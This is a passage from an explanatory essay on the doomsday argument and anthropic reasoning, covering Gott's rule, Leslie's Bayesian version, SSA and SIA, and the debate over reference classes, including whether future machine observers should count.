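Gott's rule predicts how long something will last from its present age alone, even when we know more about it. Caves (2000) illustrates the problem in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* by imagining walking in on a stranger's fiftieth birthday party. By Gott's rule, she will live between 1.3 and 1,950 more years with 95% confidence. That range is too wide to be obviously wrong, but the rule also gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Both probabilities are far too high given what we know about human lifespans.

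We also know something about what threatens humanity and what might help it survive. Bostrom makes the same objection and adds that Gott couldn't defend the rule by limiting it to cases where we have no other information, because humanity's future is not such a case.

Bostrom and Caves also object to how Gott treats the moment of observation. Gott assumes that his visit falls within the Wall's lifetime, but a visitor who came at a random date would probably find no wall. Suppose a wall is equally likely to stand for 10 years or 100 years, and its builders start at a random time in a very long period. A visitor who comes at a random date is ten times as likely to find a 100-year wall standing as a 10-year one, so seeing a wall makes the odds ten to one that it is a 100-year wall.

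The visitor then learns that the wall is in its eighth year. If a 10-year wall is standing when the visitor arrives, the chance that it is in its eighth year is one in ten. For a 100-year wall, the chance is one in a hundred. This brings the odds back to even. Caves proves that, in general, if you arrive at a random time and learn a thing's age, you can rule out lifetimes shorter than that age, but your relative confidence in the others should stay the same.

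This second objection is weaker when applied to humanity. A tourist can arrive before a wall goes up or after it comes down, but no human can observe humanity from outside its history. Bostrom says Gott's method works only if the range of possible observation points grows and shrinks with the lifetime of the thing observed, and human births meet that condition. One could still reply that existing at all is like finding the wall standing, which is roughly the idea behind SIA. The objection about ignored evidence still applies in full.

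Another objection, from Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne, is that the doomsday argument refutes itself if Gott's rule is applied to it. Gott's version is 33 years old, so the rule gives it less than a 1% chance of remaining unrefuted for another 5,100 years, but gives our species a 97.5% chance of lasting that long. The rule therefore implies that the argument will probably be refuted before humanity ends. At most, this predicts what people will come to believe, because an argument's age doesn't affect whether it is sound. The objection still adds to the case against applying Gott's rule to everything.

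### Leslie's version

Leslie uses Bayes' rule and starts from the ordinary evidence. Bostrom illustrates his version with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, and pretends that they are the only possibilities:

- H1: 200 billion
- H2: 200 trillion

Suppose that, after thinking about wars, diseases, machines and everything else that might matter, you give H1 a probability of 5% and H2 a probability of 95%. You then take into account that your birth rank is about 60 billion. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, you are equally likely to have any rank from first to last:

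P(your rank | H1) = 1 / 200 billion = 5 × 10⁻¹²

P(your rank | H2) = 1 / 200 trillion = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

Multiplying each by its prior gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ for H1 and 0.0475 × 10⁻¹³ for H2. Bayes' rule then divides the figure for H1 by the sum of the two:

P(H1 | your rank) = 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.0475) ≈ 98%

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5% to 98%, because the larger total is a thousand times the smaller, which multiplies the odds in favour of the smaller one by a thousand. Any rank up to 200 billion would give the same answer as 60 billion.

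The answer still depends on the prior, as it did with the urns:

| Probability of H1 before considering birth rank | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1% |

Someone who starts almost certain that humanity will reach 200 trillion people can remain almost certain. Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities, and he hoped the shift would persuade people to work harder to prevent disasters.

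Less extreme hypotheses give a milder result. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom discusses a case from two critics, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, in which every total number of humans who will ever live, up to about two trillion, is equally likely beforehand. Taking account of a birth rank of 60 billion then lowers the expected total by a little under half.

A strong prior is harder to justify for much larger futures. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) mentions estimates that a society spread across the galaxy could have 10²⁰ people alive at once. Even if only that many ever lived, the total would be 500 million times the 200 billion of H1. To still think such a future more likely than H1, you would need to have started with odds of more than 500 million to one in its favour, and hardly anyone could claim to be that sure that humanity will avoid every disaster.

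Lacki thinks factors of this size show that something has gone wrong. If astronomers announced finding a society spread across a galaxy, people who reasoned this way would have to conclude that the astronomers were faking the data.

Some people object that an early human could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees, but he doesn't think this counts against the argument, because a method that is usually right will still be wrong for some people. If everybody who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, nine tenths of them will be right and only the earliest tenth will be wrong.

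Critics usually accept the arithmetic but object that the probabilities of 1/200 billion and 1/200 trillion suit only someone who doesn't yet know their birth rank. Bostrom considers whether the possibility of aliens could answer this objection, and concludes that it can't. If we can't tell whether we are the only intelligent species or one of a million, we don't know our rank among all observers, but we still know that we are about the 60 billionth human. A sceptic could therefore be unsure where our species comes among all intelligent species without ever being unsure of their place within ours, and so never be in the state of ignorance that the argument needs.

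### Births, not dates

The argument concerns how many people will ever be born, so it doesn't give a date for the end of humanity. Under H1, 140 billion people are still to be born, which would take 1,000 years at 140 million births a year.

A smaller population would take longer to reach 140 billion births. If ten million people remained and each lived for 80 years, there would be 125,000 births a year, and 140 billion births would take about 1.1 million years. A biological population that machines kept on a protected Earth might well be that small. Longer lives would also lower the birth rate. Ten billion people who each lived for 10,000 years would need only a million births a year to maintain their population, so 140 billion births would take 140,000 years.

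Simpson (2016) points out in *Apocalypse Now?* that long lives no longer help if we count observer-moments, because ten billion people have the same amount of experience in a year whether they live for 80 years or 10,000. A small population still helps, since it has fewer observer-moments.

A low total is therefore compatible with early extinction, but also with a long period in which few people are alive at any time. The calculation also doesn't depend on what stops the births. A machine takeover would stop them, and so would everyone choosing to upload, if uploads aren't counted.

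### Simpson's revival with many civilisations

Supporters of SIA reply that a larger total also makes our existence more probable, which cancels the shift. Simpson tries to protect the argument from this reply by considering many civilisations at once. He treats each civilisation as an urn and its members as balls numbered in order of birth, then imagines emptying all the urns into one container and drawing a single ball.

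In an example close to one of Simpson's, the balls in each of ten urns are numbered from 1, and all twenty balls are then poured into one container. You draw a ball numbered 3. If five of the urns held three balls each and the other five held one each, the container has five balls numbered 3. If one urn held eleven balls and the other nine held one each, it has only one. Drawing a 3 therefore favours the first arrangement by five to one. Simpson argues that a low birth rank similarly favours a universe of many modest civilisations over one where most people belong to a few enormous ones.

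For the real case, he assumes almost nothing about how large civilisations usually grow. He puts our birth rank at about 100 billion, allowing for an error of a factor of three either way. For a known rank, the result is

P(total is larger than N) = rank / N

This is Gott's rule for births, now with a Bayesian derivation. It implies an even chance that fewer people will be born in the future than have been born already. At present birth rates, it would take about 700 years for future births to match past ones. Simpson estimates a 13% chance that humanity will die out this century, or a risk of about 0.2% a year.

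Simpson says SSA and SIA both lead to this result. But he assumes that the total number of observers in the universe doesn't depend on how large civilisations grow, so if civilisations are a thousand times larger, there must be a thousand times fewer civilisations. Suppose that either all civilisations reach 200 billion people or all of them reach 200 trillion, and that the universe contains 2 × 10¹⁷ people in both cases. Then there are either a million small civilisations or a thousand large ones. Each has one member who was born 60 billionth, so a million people share our birth rank if civilisations are small and only a thousand if they are large. Under SIA, this favours small civilisations by a thousand to one.

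Now suppose instead that there are a million civilisations, whatever their size. A million people then share our birth rank whether civilisations are small or large, so under SIA our rank is no evidence about size. This assumption seems more natural, because the number of planets that produce intelligent life presumably depends on their chemistry and biology, which take effect long before anything determines how long the resulting civilisations last. Simpson justifies his own assumption by saying that many small groups are as likely as one large group to make up any given total, but that doesn't explain why the universe would have more civilisations if they die young.

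So Simpson has not defeated the SIA reply, and people who accept SSA already had an argument for doom. His 0.2% figure also doesn't measure any particular danger, since he used no facts about weapons, diseases or machines to calculate it.

The calculation also works only if we don't know how large other civilisations grow. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom supposes we know that there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion. Two million people then share our birth rank, half of them in small civilisations and half in large ones, so our rank is no evidence about which kind ours is. Similarly, being only a week old is not evidence that a baby will die young, because we already know how long people live. But we don't know the mix of civilisations, so under SSA our low birth rank is evidence that small ones are common, and therefore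 that ours is more likely to be small.

### The Noonday Argument

Gott's interval leaves out the possibility that we live very near the beginning or the end of human history. Lacki tells a parable about a teacher who instead leaves out the middle of that history. Copernicus taught that we are not at the centre of the universe, so the teacher reasons that we can't be at the centre of history either. About 109 billion people have been born, so the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to be born is not within about 10% of 109 billion. This reasoning allows for no more births at all or for countless trillions.

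If our place in history is random, the teacher's interval is as valid as Gott's, because each leaves out 5% of the possible places. Lacki shows that one can make such an interval by leaving out the places around any point in history. So the idea that we are not in a special place does not favour Gott's interval over the others.

The parable doesn't make a vast future more likely, though. If our place in history is random, the chance that the future holds more than 39 times as many people as the past is still 2.5%, whichever interval the teacher announces. Lacki accepts that the parable doesn't undermine the Bayesian version, where a larger total number of people becomes less probable because it makes any particular birth rank less likely.

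He objects to that version by arguing that SSA would also support solipsism, the belief that nobody else exists. Suppose you give solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If about 100 billion people have existed, the chance that a randomly chosen person would be you is one in 100 billion, but if you are the only person, the chance is 100%. The odds in favour of solipsism therefore rise by a factor of 100 billion, and you should now be 99% sure that you are alone.

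Lacki also describes a way to avoid favouring solipsism. Solipsism is many hypotheses, one for each person who might be the only real one, and yours gets only a small share of the original one-in-a-billion probability, which cancels the increase. But the same reasoning doesn't remove the doomsday argument, because a short human history always consists of the earliest people rather than an arbitrary selection from a long one. Nobody can be the 60 billionth human unless the others came first.

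Lacki therefore proposes a different rule, that only facts about the world, not facts about which person you are, can directly support or undermine a theory of the world. The 109 billionth human exists whether the total number of humans who ever live turns out to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, so under this rule, learning that you are that person is no reason to prefer the smaller total. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), a later paper, reaches a similar result by treating a person's birth rank as one of the details that define her. Her existence then rules out totals below her rank but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others.

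Lacki's rule allows some reasoning from samples. If an urn holds either one ball or ten and you draw number 1, he gets the usual probability of 10/11 that it holds only one, because which ball you drew is a fact about the world. He also allows an outsider to use the doomsday argument in some cases. An alien who looks for the nearest living civilisation, finds us and learns our age has some reason to think that such civilisations are short-lived. This doesn't apply if the alien might just as easily have arrived before or after our time, as with Caves's tourist.

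Under the simplest form of the rule, every possible result of some experiments would favour the larger world, and Lacki has to revise the rule to prevent this. Supporters of SSA can also reject the rule's starting point, because they think a person who learns their own place can reason back to the size of the group. Lacki accepts only the reverse inference, which the prisoners in the hundred cells make when they reason from the group to their own cell.

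## Would the argument predict extinction, or only an end to beings like us?

The total number of human births could be low even if the future is full of successors whom nobody calls human. Supporters of the doomsday argument therefore need to say which successors, if any, should be counted.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom lists several ways to accept the reasoning without expecting early extinction. One could hold a strong prior, expect the population to shrink, or suppose that there will be infinitely many humans, in which case everybody is infinitely early and it is unclear what the argument implies. People may also evolve, or redesign themselves, into "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. Our low birth rank would then be evidence only that this change will come before the total number of humans who have ever lived grows vastly larger. In *Doomsday Closing Argument*,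 a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) called the question of what belongs in the reference class perhaps the biggest philosophical problem left in anthropic reasoning.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, imagines that our descendants colonise the galaxy only after implanting computers in their brains. Suppose that, before we consider our birth rank, humanity is equally likely to end after 100 billion births or to colonise the galaxy and reach 100 trillion. If people with implants count as human, our birth rank lowers the probability of colonisation from 50% to about 0.1%. If they don't count, the number of humans is about the same either way and the probability stays at 50%. Neal thinks it ridiculous that an ethical judgement about who is human should change anyone's confidence that our descendants will reach other stars.

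### Four futures for biological people

A small calculation shows how much the prediction depends on whether machines count. Suppose that only four futures are possible, each with a prior probability of 25%. In two of them, 200 billion biological humans ever live, and in the other two, 200 trillion do. In each pair, one future has no machine observers and the other has 10¹⁵, assuming that machines can have experiences. Your birth rank is 60 billion whether or not machines count, because no machine observer exists yet.

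| Future | Biological humans | Machine observers | Probability if only biological humans count | Probability if machines count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2 × 10¹¹ | none | 49.95% | 99.86% |
| Replacement | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 49.95% | 0.02% |
| Coexistence | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Biological future without machine minds | 2 × 10¹⁴ | none | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Under SSA, the chance of having your birth rank is 1 divided by the number of observers in the class. The equal priors cancel, so the probability of each future is its own chance divided by the sum of all four. If only biological humans count, the chance is 5 × 10⁻¹² for extinction and for replacement, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each of the other two. So

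P(extinction | your rank) = 5 / (5 + 5 + 0.005 + 0.005) ≈ 49.95%,

and replacement has the same probability. Birth rank cannot help us tell these two futures apart, because they contain equally many biological humans.

If machines count too, the total for replacement rises to 1.0002 × 10¹⁵ and the total for coexistence to 1.2 × 10¹⁵. The other two totals do not change. In units of 10⁻¹², the four chances are now 5, 0.0010, 0.0008 and 0.005, which gives

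P(extinction | your rank) = 5 / (5 + 0.0010 + 0.0008 + 0.005) ≈ 99.86%.

In both columns, the probability that 200 trillion biological people will ever live falls from 50% to about 0.1%, whether or not the reference class includes machines. So the idea that humans might leave the reference class instead of dying is reassuring only to someone who would be content with machine successors. The probability that such successors will exist stays at 50% if only biological humans count, but falls to nearly zero if machines count too.

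Like any low total, the one in the replacement row is compatible with people dying out, uploading themselves or living on for a very long time as a small protected population.

The choice of reference class matters even more to someone who starts out thinking extinction unlikely. Suppose your prior is 1% for extinction and 33% for each of the other futures. If only biological humans count, your probability of extinction rises to about 3%, and nearly all the rest goes to replacement. If machines count, the same priors and the same facts about the world give extinction a probability of about 96%.

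### Leslie's free choice of class

John Leslie suggested that the choice might not matter much. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he points out that the next few centuries would be heavily populated if humanity avoided disaster. He thought people were unlikely in that time to transfer human thought to machines in a way that led anyone to call the machines human. The argument could therefore give us reason to fear disaster in those centuries, whatever we thought about the distant future. Bostrom answered in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the subject expected machines with human-level thinking before 2050.

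Leslie also proposed that we may choose the class to suit our question. Suppose you want to know how many red balls an urn contains, but "red" shades into orange and pink. You can define "red" narrowly or broadly, as long as you apply the same definition to the ball you draw. Similarly, Leslie thought we could count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out if we are interested only in people like us.

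The ball is drawn from the whole urn however we define "red", but redefining "human" changes the group from which we treat ourselves as drawn. It therefore changes the evidence as well as the question. "Extinction" means the same event in both columns of the table, so nobody can rationally assign it a probability of both 50% and 99.9%.

Bostrom shows how badly a free choice of reference class can go wrong, using a class that contains only people born on the day you were or later. If humanity survives long after your birth, you are exceptionally early in this class, so by this reasoning you should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie replied that the prior probability offsets this, because someone born with a full knowledge of history would have thought it extremely improbable that humanity would end in the week of their birth.

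Bostrom doesn't think that adjusting the prior can compensate for the choice of reference class, because different classes give different answers from the same prior. He imagines someone who gives a 25% probability to humanity ending before 2100, and who could use either the class of all humans or the class of humans who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early end would mean 70 billion humans in all, of whom 5 billion know about the discovery, while survival would mean 150 billion humans, of whom 80 billion know. The probability of an early end then rises to 42% if the class is all humans, and to 84% if it is only those who know about the discovery. No adjustment to the person's single prior could make both results correct.

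Bostrom gives another example. Suppose that doctors may one day remove haemophilia from the human gene pool, long before humanity ends. If they succeeded, a haemophiliac alive now would be less unusually early among all haemophiliacs, but Bostrom thinks this gives her no special reason to expect the treatment to work. A biological human reasons in the same way as this haemophiliac if she expects machines to replace biology because that would make her more typical of biological humans.

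### Whether every class has its own end

Alexey Turchin accepts that different reference classes give different forecasts but does not see this as a problem. In *Each reference class has its own end*, he describes himself as a mammal, a Russian and a member of the forum LessWrong. Mammals have existed for about 200 million years, so they may last a few hundred million more. Russians have existed for about 1,000 years and may last another thousand, while LessWrong, which was 13 years old when he wrote, has an even chance of lasting another 13. These forecasts conflict only if everything must end in one catastrophe. Turchin finds each forecast plausible on its own, because the brightening Sun will make complex life on Earth impossible within hundreds of millions of years, and nations and organisations typically last about as long as he predicts.

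Turchin's explanation that forecasts of different events can all be right works for replacement, which would end the class of biological humans but not the class of all thinking beings from Earth. It doesn't work for extinction, which would end both classes at once. A person reasoning as a biological human gives extinction a probability of 50%, but the same person reasoning as a thinking being gives it 99.9%, so the two forecasts conflict about the same event.

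He restricts the idea with two conditions. Belonging to one class should be independent of belonging to another, and it should not affect whether you think about the question. The class of mammals fails the second condition because most mammals cannot make predictions about the end of the world. *The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics*, which collects 38 rules and related ideas, includes a "universal" SSA with similar restrictions. Under that rule, you are a random member of every class you belong to, provided the classes are independent. The class of biological humans lies inside the class of all observers, so the two are not independent and we cannot use both under this rule.

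### Where to draw the line

The simplest fixed reference class is all observers. Bostrom's 1998 message gives two reasons for excluding non-observers. If you could just as easily have been a grain of sand, it is an astonishing coincidence that you turned out to be a person. It is also unclear what would count as a member of a class that included non-observers, since the bacteria in your gut might count separately or only as parts of you.

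Excluding sand is much easier than deciding which animals and machines to include. Neal objects that if great apes might be observers, our confidence that humanity will colonise the galaxy would have to depend on research into whether apes can learn language. He also gives an example from archaeology, in which researchers discover that an extra 100 billion people lived in ancient China. Our birth rank then rises from 60 billion to 160 billion, so the total number of people if humanity ends early must also rise, from 100 billion to 200 billion. The odds against a total of 100 trillion fall from 1,000:1 to 500:1. A supporter of the argument could accept this, because evidence about past numbers is relevant to anyone who takes birth ranks seriously. The ape example is harder to accept, because researchers could agree on all the facts about apes and still disagree about whether apes are observers.

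Neal also questions why the members of the class should be individuals, and suggests that intellectual communities might be a better unit, since people usually work on such questions together. Modern communications have joined the world into a single community, but there used to be many. Suppose there were 1,000 before ours, and a collapse of civilisation would produce another 1,000. Suppose also that a civilisation that spread across the galaxy would stay in contact and remain one community. Finding ourselves in the present community would then favour the galactic future by about two to one, whereas the usual argument, which also uses SSA, makes that future less likely.

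Another proposal is to limit the reference class to those who could ask the question. *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), a LessWrong post, asks how much teaching we would be allowed to give them. Some earlier human species might have understood the argument after half an hour's explanation, others after years of study, and there is no obvious cutoff. Restricting the class to people who have actually understood the argument gives a clearer boundary, but then the class might end only because people had lost interest in the argument.

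Turchin takes this narrower class seriously and calls its members "qualified observers". His table dates their first appearance to around 1970. He infers that a class so new will probably end soon, most likely in a catastrophe. Commenters on his post suggest that people may instead stop using SSA. Turchin replies that even a few enthusiasts in every millennium would eventually outnumber those alive now. For instance, if 10,000 people had thought about the argument so far, and only 100 did so in each future millennium, a billion years would add 100 million. So if humanity survives that long, we are still surprisingly early.

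The proposal is even less clear once there are machines. A machine far more capable than people could certainly understand the doomsday argument, so a class of everyone who *could* ask the question would include the 10¹⁵ machines in the table, and the probability of extinction would again be nearly 100%. If the class included only those who actually *do* ask it, most of the machines might be left out, because they might settle the question quickly and lose interest. The forecast for biological people would then depend on how many machines ask the question.

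### Observers who cannot tell which one they are

Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, start with a smaller reference class that is harder to dispute. If several observers have exactly the same memories, thoughts and experiences as you, you cannot tell which of them you are, so your reference class must include them all. Assuming that an accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious, the class also includes any accurate simulation of you.

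If your reference class contained only you, the doomsday argument would no longer work. People and machines of the distant future will know things that you don't, so they would be outside your class, and you would be certain to find yourself in your own position whichever of the four futures was real. Each future would therefore keep its 25% probability, if we ignore the possibility that some of them contain copies of you.

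Even this small class has unclear boundaries. Schneider and Olum imagine a computer that calculates a simulated brain's states, and a second computer that only copies them. The second passes through exactly the same states as the first, so it is hard to say why it should not count. If it does count, it seems wrong to exclude a computer that copies the states later from a magnetic tape, and then perhaps the tape itself, even if nothing ever reads it. They find no clear place to stop, and consider this deeply troubling for anthropic reasoning.

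Counting duplicates separately has another odd result. A computer that does every calculation twice for reliability might count as two observers, and a brain, which is far more redundant, might count as many. Schneider and Olum mention in a footnote that this could weaken the doomsday argument, although they find the idea unattractive. If each biological human counted as 5,000 observers and each machine as one, the 200 billion humans in the replacement row would equal the 10¹⁵ machines in number of observers. We would then be fairly typical even if machines replaced us, and the odds for extinction over replacement would fall from about 5,000:1 to 2:1.

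Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory* that your reference class must contain more than your exact duplicates. He describes two equally likely theories, each with three rooms and one person in each room. On the first theory two of the three people have black beards, and on the second only one does. You have a black beard. If all three people are in your class, the chance of this is 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so the first theory's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the class contains only people with the same evidence as you, everyone in it has a black beard on either theory, so seeing your beard doesn't change the probabilities.

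Physics would face the same problem in a very large universe, because every possible measurement result would be observed somewhere, if only through faulty equipment. To learn from a measurement, a physicist has to assume that she is probably not one of the few whose equipment failed. She can reason this way only if her reference class includes physicists who got other results.

### A class that depends on what the observer knows

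Bostrom's argument about the three rooms rules out a reference class containing only exact duplicates, but it doesn't show that the class must include every observer who will ever live. He proposes that the reference class may differ between observer-moments. He illustrates this with the case in which a machine creates one black-bearded man if a coin lands tails, and a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man if it lands heads. In his modified version, each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and we count one observer-moment per man per hour.

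Tails produces two observer-moments, and in one of them the man knows he has a black beard. Heads produces four, and again only one includes this knowledge. If all the moments belong to the same class, the chance of being in a moment with this knowledge is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so a man who sees his black beard should give tails a probability of 2/3. If moments with this knowledge instead have their own class, everyone in that class has a black beard however the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2, as it was in the dark. Bostrom therefore avoids the shift without using SIA.

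This seems to break Bayes' rule. In the dark, the man would have said that tails has a probability of 2/3 if his beard is black. When he learns that it is black, he says the probability is 1/2. Bostrom answers that the man has lost a fact as well as gained one, because "this moment is in the dark" is no longer true now that "this" refers to a different moment. Bayes' rule tells him what to do when he adds a fact to what he already knew, so Bostrom thinks it doesn't settle this case.

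Bostrom claims that changing the class is permissible, not required. Even so, his reply would justify too much without some other restriction. Time passes during every observation, so anyone who disliked a result could justify changing the class by saying they had lost the fact that they had not yet looked. Bostrom's main reason for changing classes here is that keeping one universal class leads to conclusions he finds unbelievable, including the doomsday argument, so people who find those conclusions believable need not follow him.

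If the reference class included only the observer-moments of people alive today, each of the four futures in the table would stay at 25%, because all four contain the same number of these moments. This class is broader than the class of exact duplicates, because it also includes scientists whose measurements went wrong.

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, Bostrom suggests that anthropic reasoning is more rigorous the less it requires of the reference class. The doomsday argument does badly by this standard, for reasons he gives in a passage that a commenter on *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* quotes. The argument works only if our reference class contains many observer-moments from the distant future. But the beings of that time may have very different beliefs and concerns, and their minds may not run on brains like ours. Bostrom concludes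 that the argument can persuade people who already accept a very inclusive class, but that nobody else is obliged to accept one.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which also varies from person to person. Neal rejects the comparison. When two people have different priors, they disagree about the world, and one of them may be able to point to evidence. But people who agree about everything the world contains and what it is like can still reach very different probabilities of extinction if they choose different classes. Neal's objection is serious because no observation could show which of them had chosen correctly.

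### Full indexical conditioning

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman argue that the choice of class does not affect any substantive conclusion, provided that the class is large enough for the question. Their method, full indexical conditioning, starts from everything that one particular reasoner knows about herself. They call her Alice, and her evidence has two factors:

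P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

As under SSA, "selected" means only that she reasons as if she were a random member of the class.

Suppose Alice was born in Wales and doesn't know how many people live in Wales or the United States. Every Welsh person has the same tiny chance of matching all her details, including her middle name and childhood pet, so the existence factor is proportional to the population of Wales. If the class is everyone in the two countries, the selection factor is 1 divided by their combined population. The product of the two factors is proportional to Wales's share of that combined population. If Alice initially treated every possible share as equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

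Now let the class be everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this population equals the British share of it times the Welsh share of Britain's population. Alice's evidence supports a high value for each of these shares, including the Welsh share of Britain, and would do so in a still larger class. Brewer and colleagues conclude that different classes seem to give conflicting answers only because people write the problem in terms of population sizes instead of proportions.

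In the doomsday argument, Alice's birth rank is one of her details, so the existence factor is the same for every total above that rank. But the selection factor is 1/N, where N is the total, which restores the full doomsday shift.

They then compare *Homo sapiens* with the whole genus *Homo*, which also includes our extinct relatives. If *Homo sapiens* makes up a fraction f of the genus,

1 / (size of *Homo*) = f × 1 / (size of *Homo sapiens*).

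Choosing Alice from the genus *Homo* instead of the species *Homo sapiens* multiplies her selection factor by f, the fraction of the genus who are *Homo sapiens*. If f is the same on every hypothesis, it cancels and the choice makes no difference. Otherwise it has to stay in the calculation. Suppose that 50 billion members of earlier human species have lived. Then f is 80% if there are 200 billion *Homo sapiens* in total, and almost 100% if there are 200 trillion. The odds in favour of the smaller total are 800 to one if Alice is chosen from the genus and 1,000 to one if she is chosen from the species, a difference that hardly anyone would care about.

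The fraction varies far more when we count machines as observers. Biological humans are all of the observers in the extinction row of the table, one in 5,001 in the replacement row and one in six in the coexistence row. By Brewer and colleagues' standard, a reference class of only biological humans is too small to tell us whether machines will follow us. We would have to include machines and accept a 99.86% probability of extinction.

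Even if we ask only how many biological humans there will be, the answer can depend on whether the reference class includes machines. Across the four futures it hardly does, since the probability of the smaller biological total is 99.90% without machines in the class and 99.88% with them. But this agreement depends on the particular futures considered. Suppose we learned that 10¹⁵ machine observers will certainly exist, so that only replacement and coexistence remain. If only biological humans count, replacement has a probability of 99.9%. If machines count too, its probability is only about 55%, because the totals for the two futures are nearly equal, at 1.0002 × 10¹⁵ and 1.2 × 10¹⁵. In the larger class, our birth rank therefore gives us almost no evidence about whether biological people will survive alongside the machines.

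The two classes would agree if machines outnumbered biological humans by the same ratio in both futures, with 10¹⁸ machines under coexistence instead of 10¹⁵. Brewer and colleagues note that the simple result needs the proportions to be independent beforehand, and that in practice they usually are not. There is good reason to expect dependence here, because energy and materials would probably limit the number of machines. The Earth has a minute share of both, so the number would hardly change if people kept the Earth. Counting a class as large enough only when it includes everything whose numbers are connected with the answer would favour the widest possible class, which Bostrom says nobody has to accept.

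Brewer and colleagues also explain why a class can be too small. If Alice's class contained only herself, the selection factor would vanish, and the existence factor would make her favour theories with enormous populations. That is a danger in the Welsh example but not in the table, because a 60 billionth human exists in all four futures. The existence factor therefore favours none of them, and a class limited to people alive today returns the prior of 25% for each. Brewer and colleagues would say that this class is too small for a question about the future, but their example gives Bostrom no reason to agree.

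The choice of reference class has no effect on the result under SIA, as Crisford explained. Neal adds the condition that the class must include everyone who has exactly your evidence. Each row of the table has one such person, so each future stays at 25% whether or not the class includes machines.

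## Why are we biological, if most minds will be machines?

If 10¹⁵ conscious machines follow 200 billion biological people, only about one observer in 5,000 is biological. Someone who knew nothing about themselves except that they were an observer should then bet on being a machine. Nearly everyone who made that bet would win, but we would lose. So if we accept SSA and count machines in our reference class, the fact that we are biological is a reason to doubt that conscious machines will ever be so numerous.

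The doomsday argument reaches much the same conclusion from birth rank. But the argument from being biological does not depend on birth order, so it also applies to machines that may already exist on other planets.

### Gott, Hanson and Olum

In the *New Scientist* article *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) considers people who expect computers or genetic engineering to give us longer-lasting descendants. If some discovery guaranteed our lineage a billion years, and births were spread evenly over that time, only one in ten million of its members would live in the century of the discovery. Gott therefore thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence to live just before such a discovery. He is not surprised that we live in a century of many discoveries, since people make discoveries and most people live when the population is large. He suggests that anyone who expects such a life-extending discovery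 for our lineage should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

In August 1998 the economist Robin Hanson raised several objections to the doomsday argument on the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed future technology. One was that we might have very different descendants instead of dying out. He also thought it unfair to count everything at least as intelligent as we are as "like us". If we leave out less intelligent creatures, he said, we should leave out more intelligent ones too.

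Bostrom (1998), in *Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, accepted that such a "metamorphosis" might be a real alternative to doom, but thought it posed problems for people who hope to become posthuman themselves. Presumably this is because very few of the observer-moments of somebody who lived for thousands of years as a posthuman would be human, so they would be unlikely to find themselves in one. He added that our not being posthuman may also be evidence about aliens. If there are many alien species, almost all must die out before becoming posthuman, and we have no reason to expect to do better.

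In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum finds a similar difficulty without considering the future. He starts from cosmic inflation, most versions of which imply an infinite universe where every possible kind of civilisation exists somewhere. Some of these civilisations began billions of years before ours and have filled their galaxies. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a planet worth settling, and 10¹⁰ people live on each, a civilisation that fills the galaxy has 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if only one civilisation in ten has grown this large, as Olum assumes, only about one observer in 100 million belongs to a small civilisation.

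For people like us to be typical, fewer than about one civilisation in a billion could grow that large. Olum can think of many things that might stop a civilisation, but none that would stop so many. His best suggestion is a series of obstacles. If there were nine, and each stopped 90% of the civilisations that reached it, one in a billion would get through. He considers even this somewhat implausible.

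Gott takes the puzzle as evidence about the future, but Olum thinks the anthropic reasoning may be wrong. Someone who finds it plausible that conscious machines will stay rare can follow Gott, but anyone who finds it incredible that 999,999,999 civilisations in every billion stay small has good reason to suspect the anthropic rule that implies it.

### Pereira's argument

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, formalises the case against future machines. He first has to deal with animals, because if mice are conscious, humans are already a tiny minority of Earth's conscious beings, and a random observer-moment would almost certainly belong to something much simpler than a person. We would then be so atypical of present minds that we could hardly assume we were typical of all minds, past and future.

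His solution is to weight each observer-moment by how much consciousness it contains. He calls this the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, but "size-weighted sampling" describes it better. If there are nᵢ moments of kind i, each containing an amount sᵢ of consciousness, then

P(your moment is of kind i) = nᵢsᵢ / (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …)

Suppose one moment of a person's experience contains as much consciousness as a thousand moments of a mouse's. On an island with one person and 500 mice, a randomly chosen moment of experience would probably be a mouse's, but the person would have two thirds of the consciousness.

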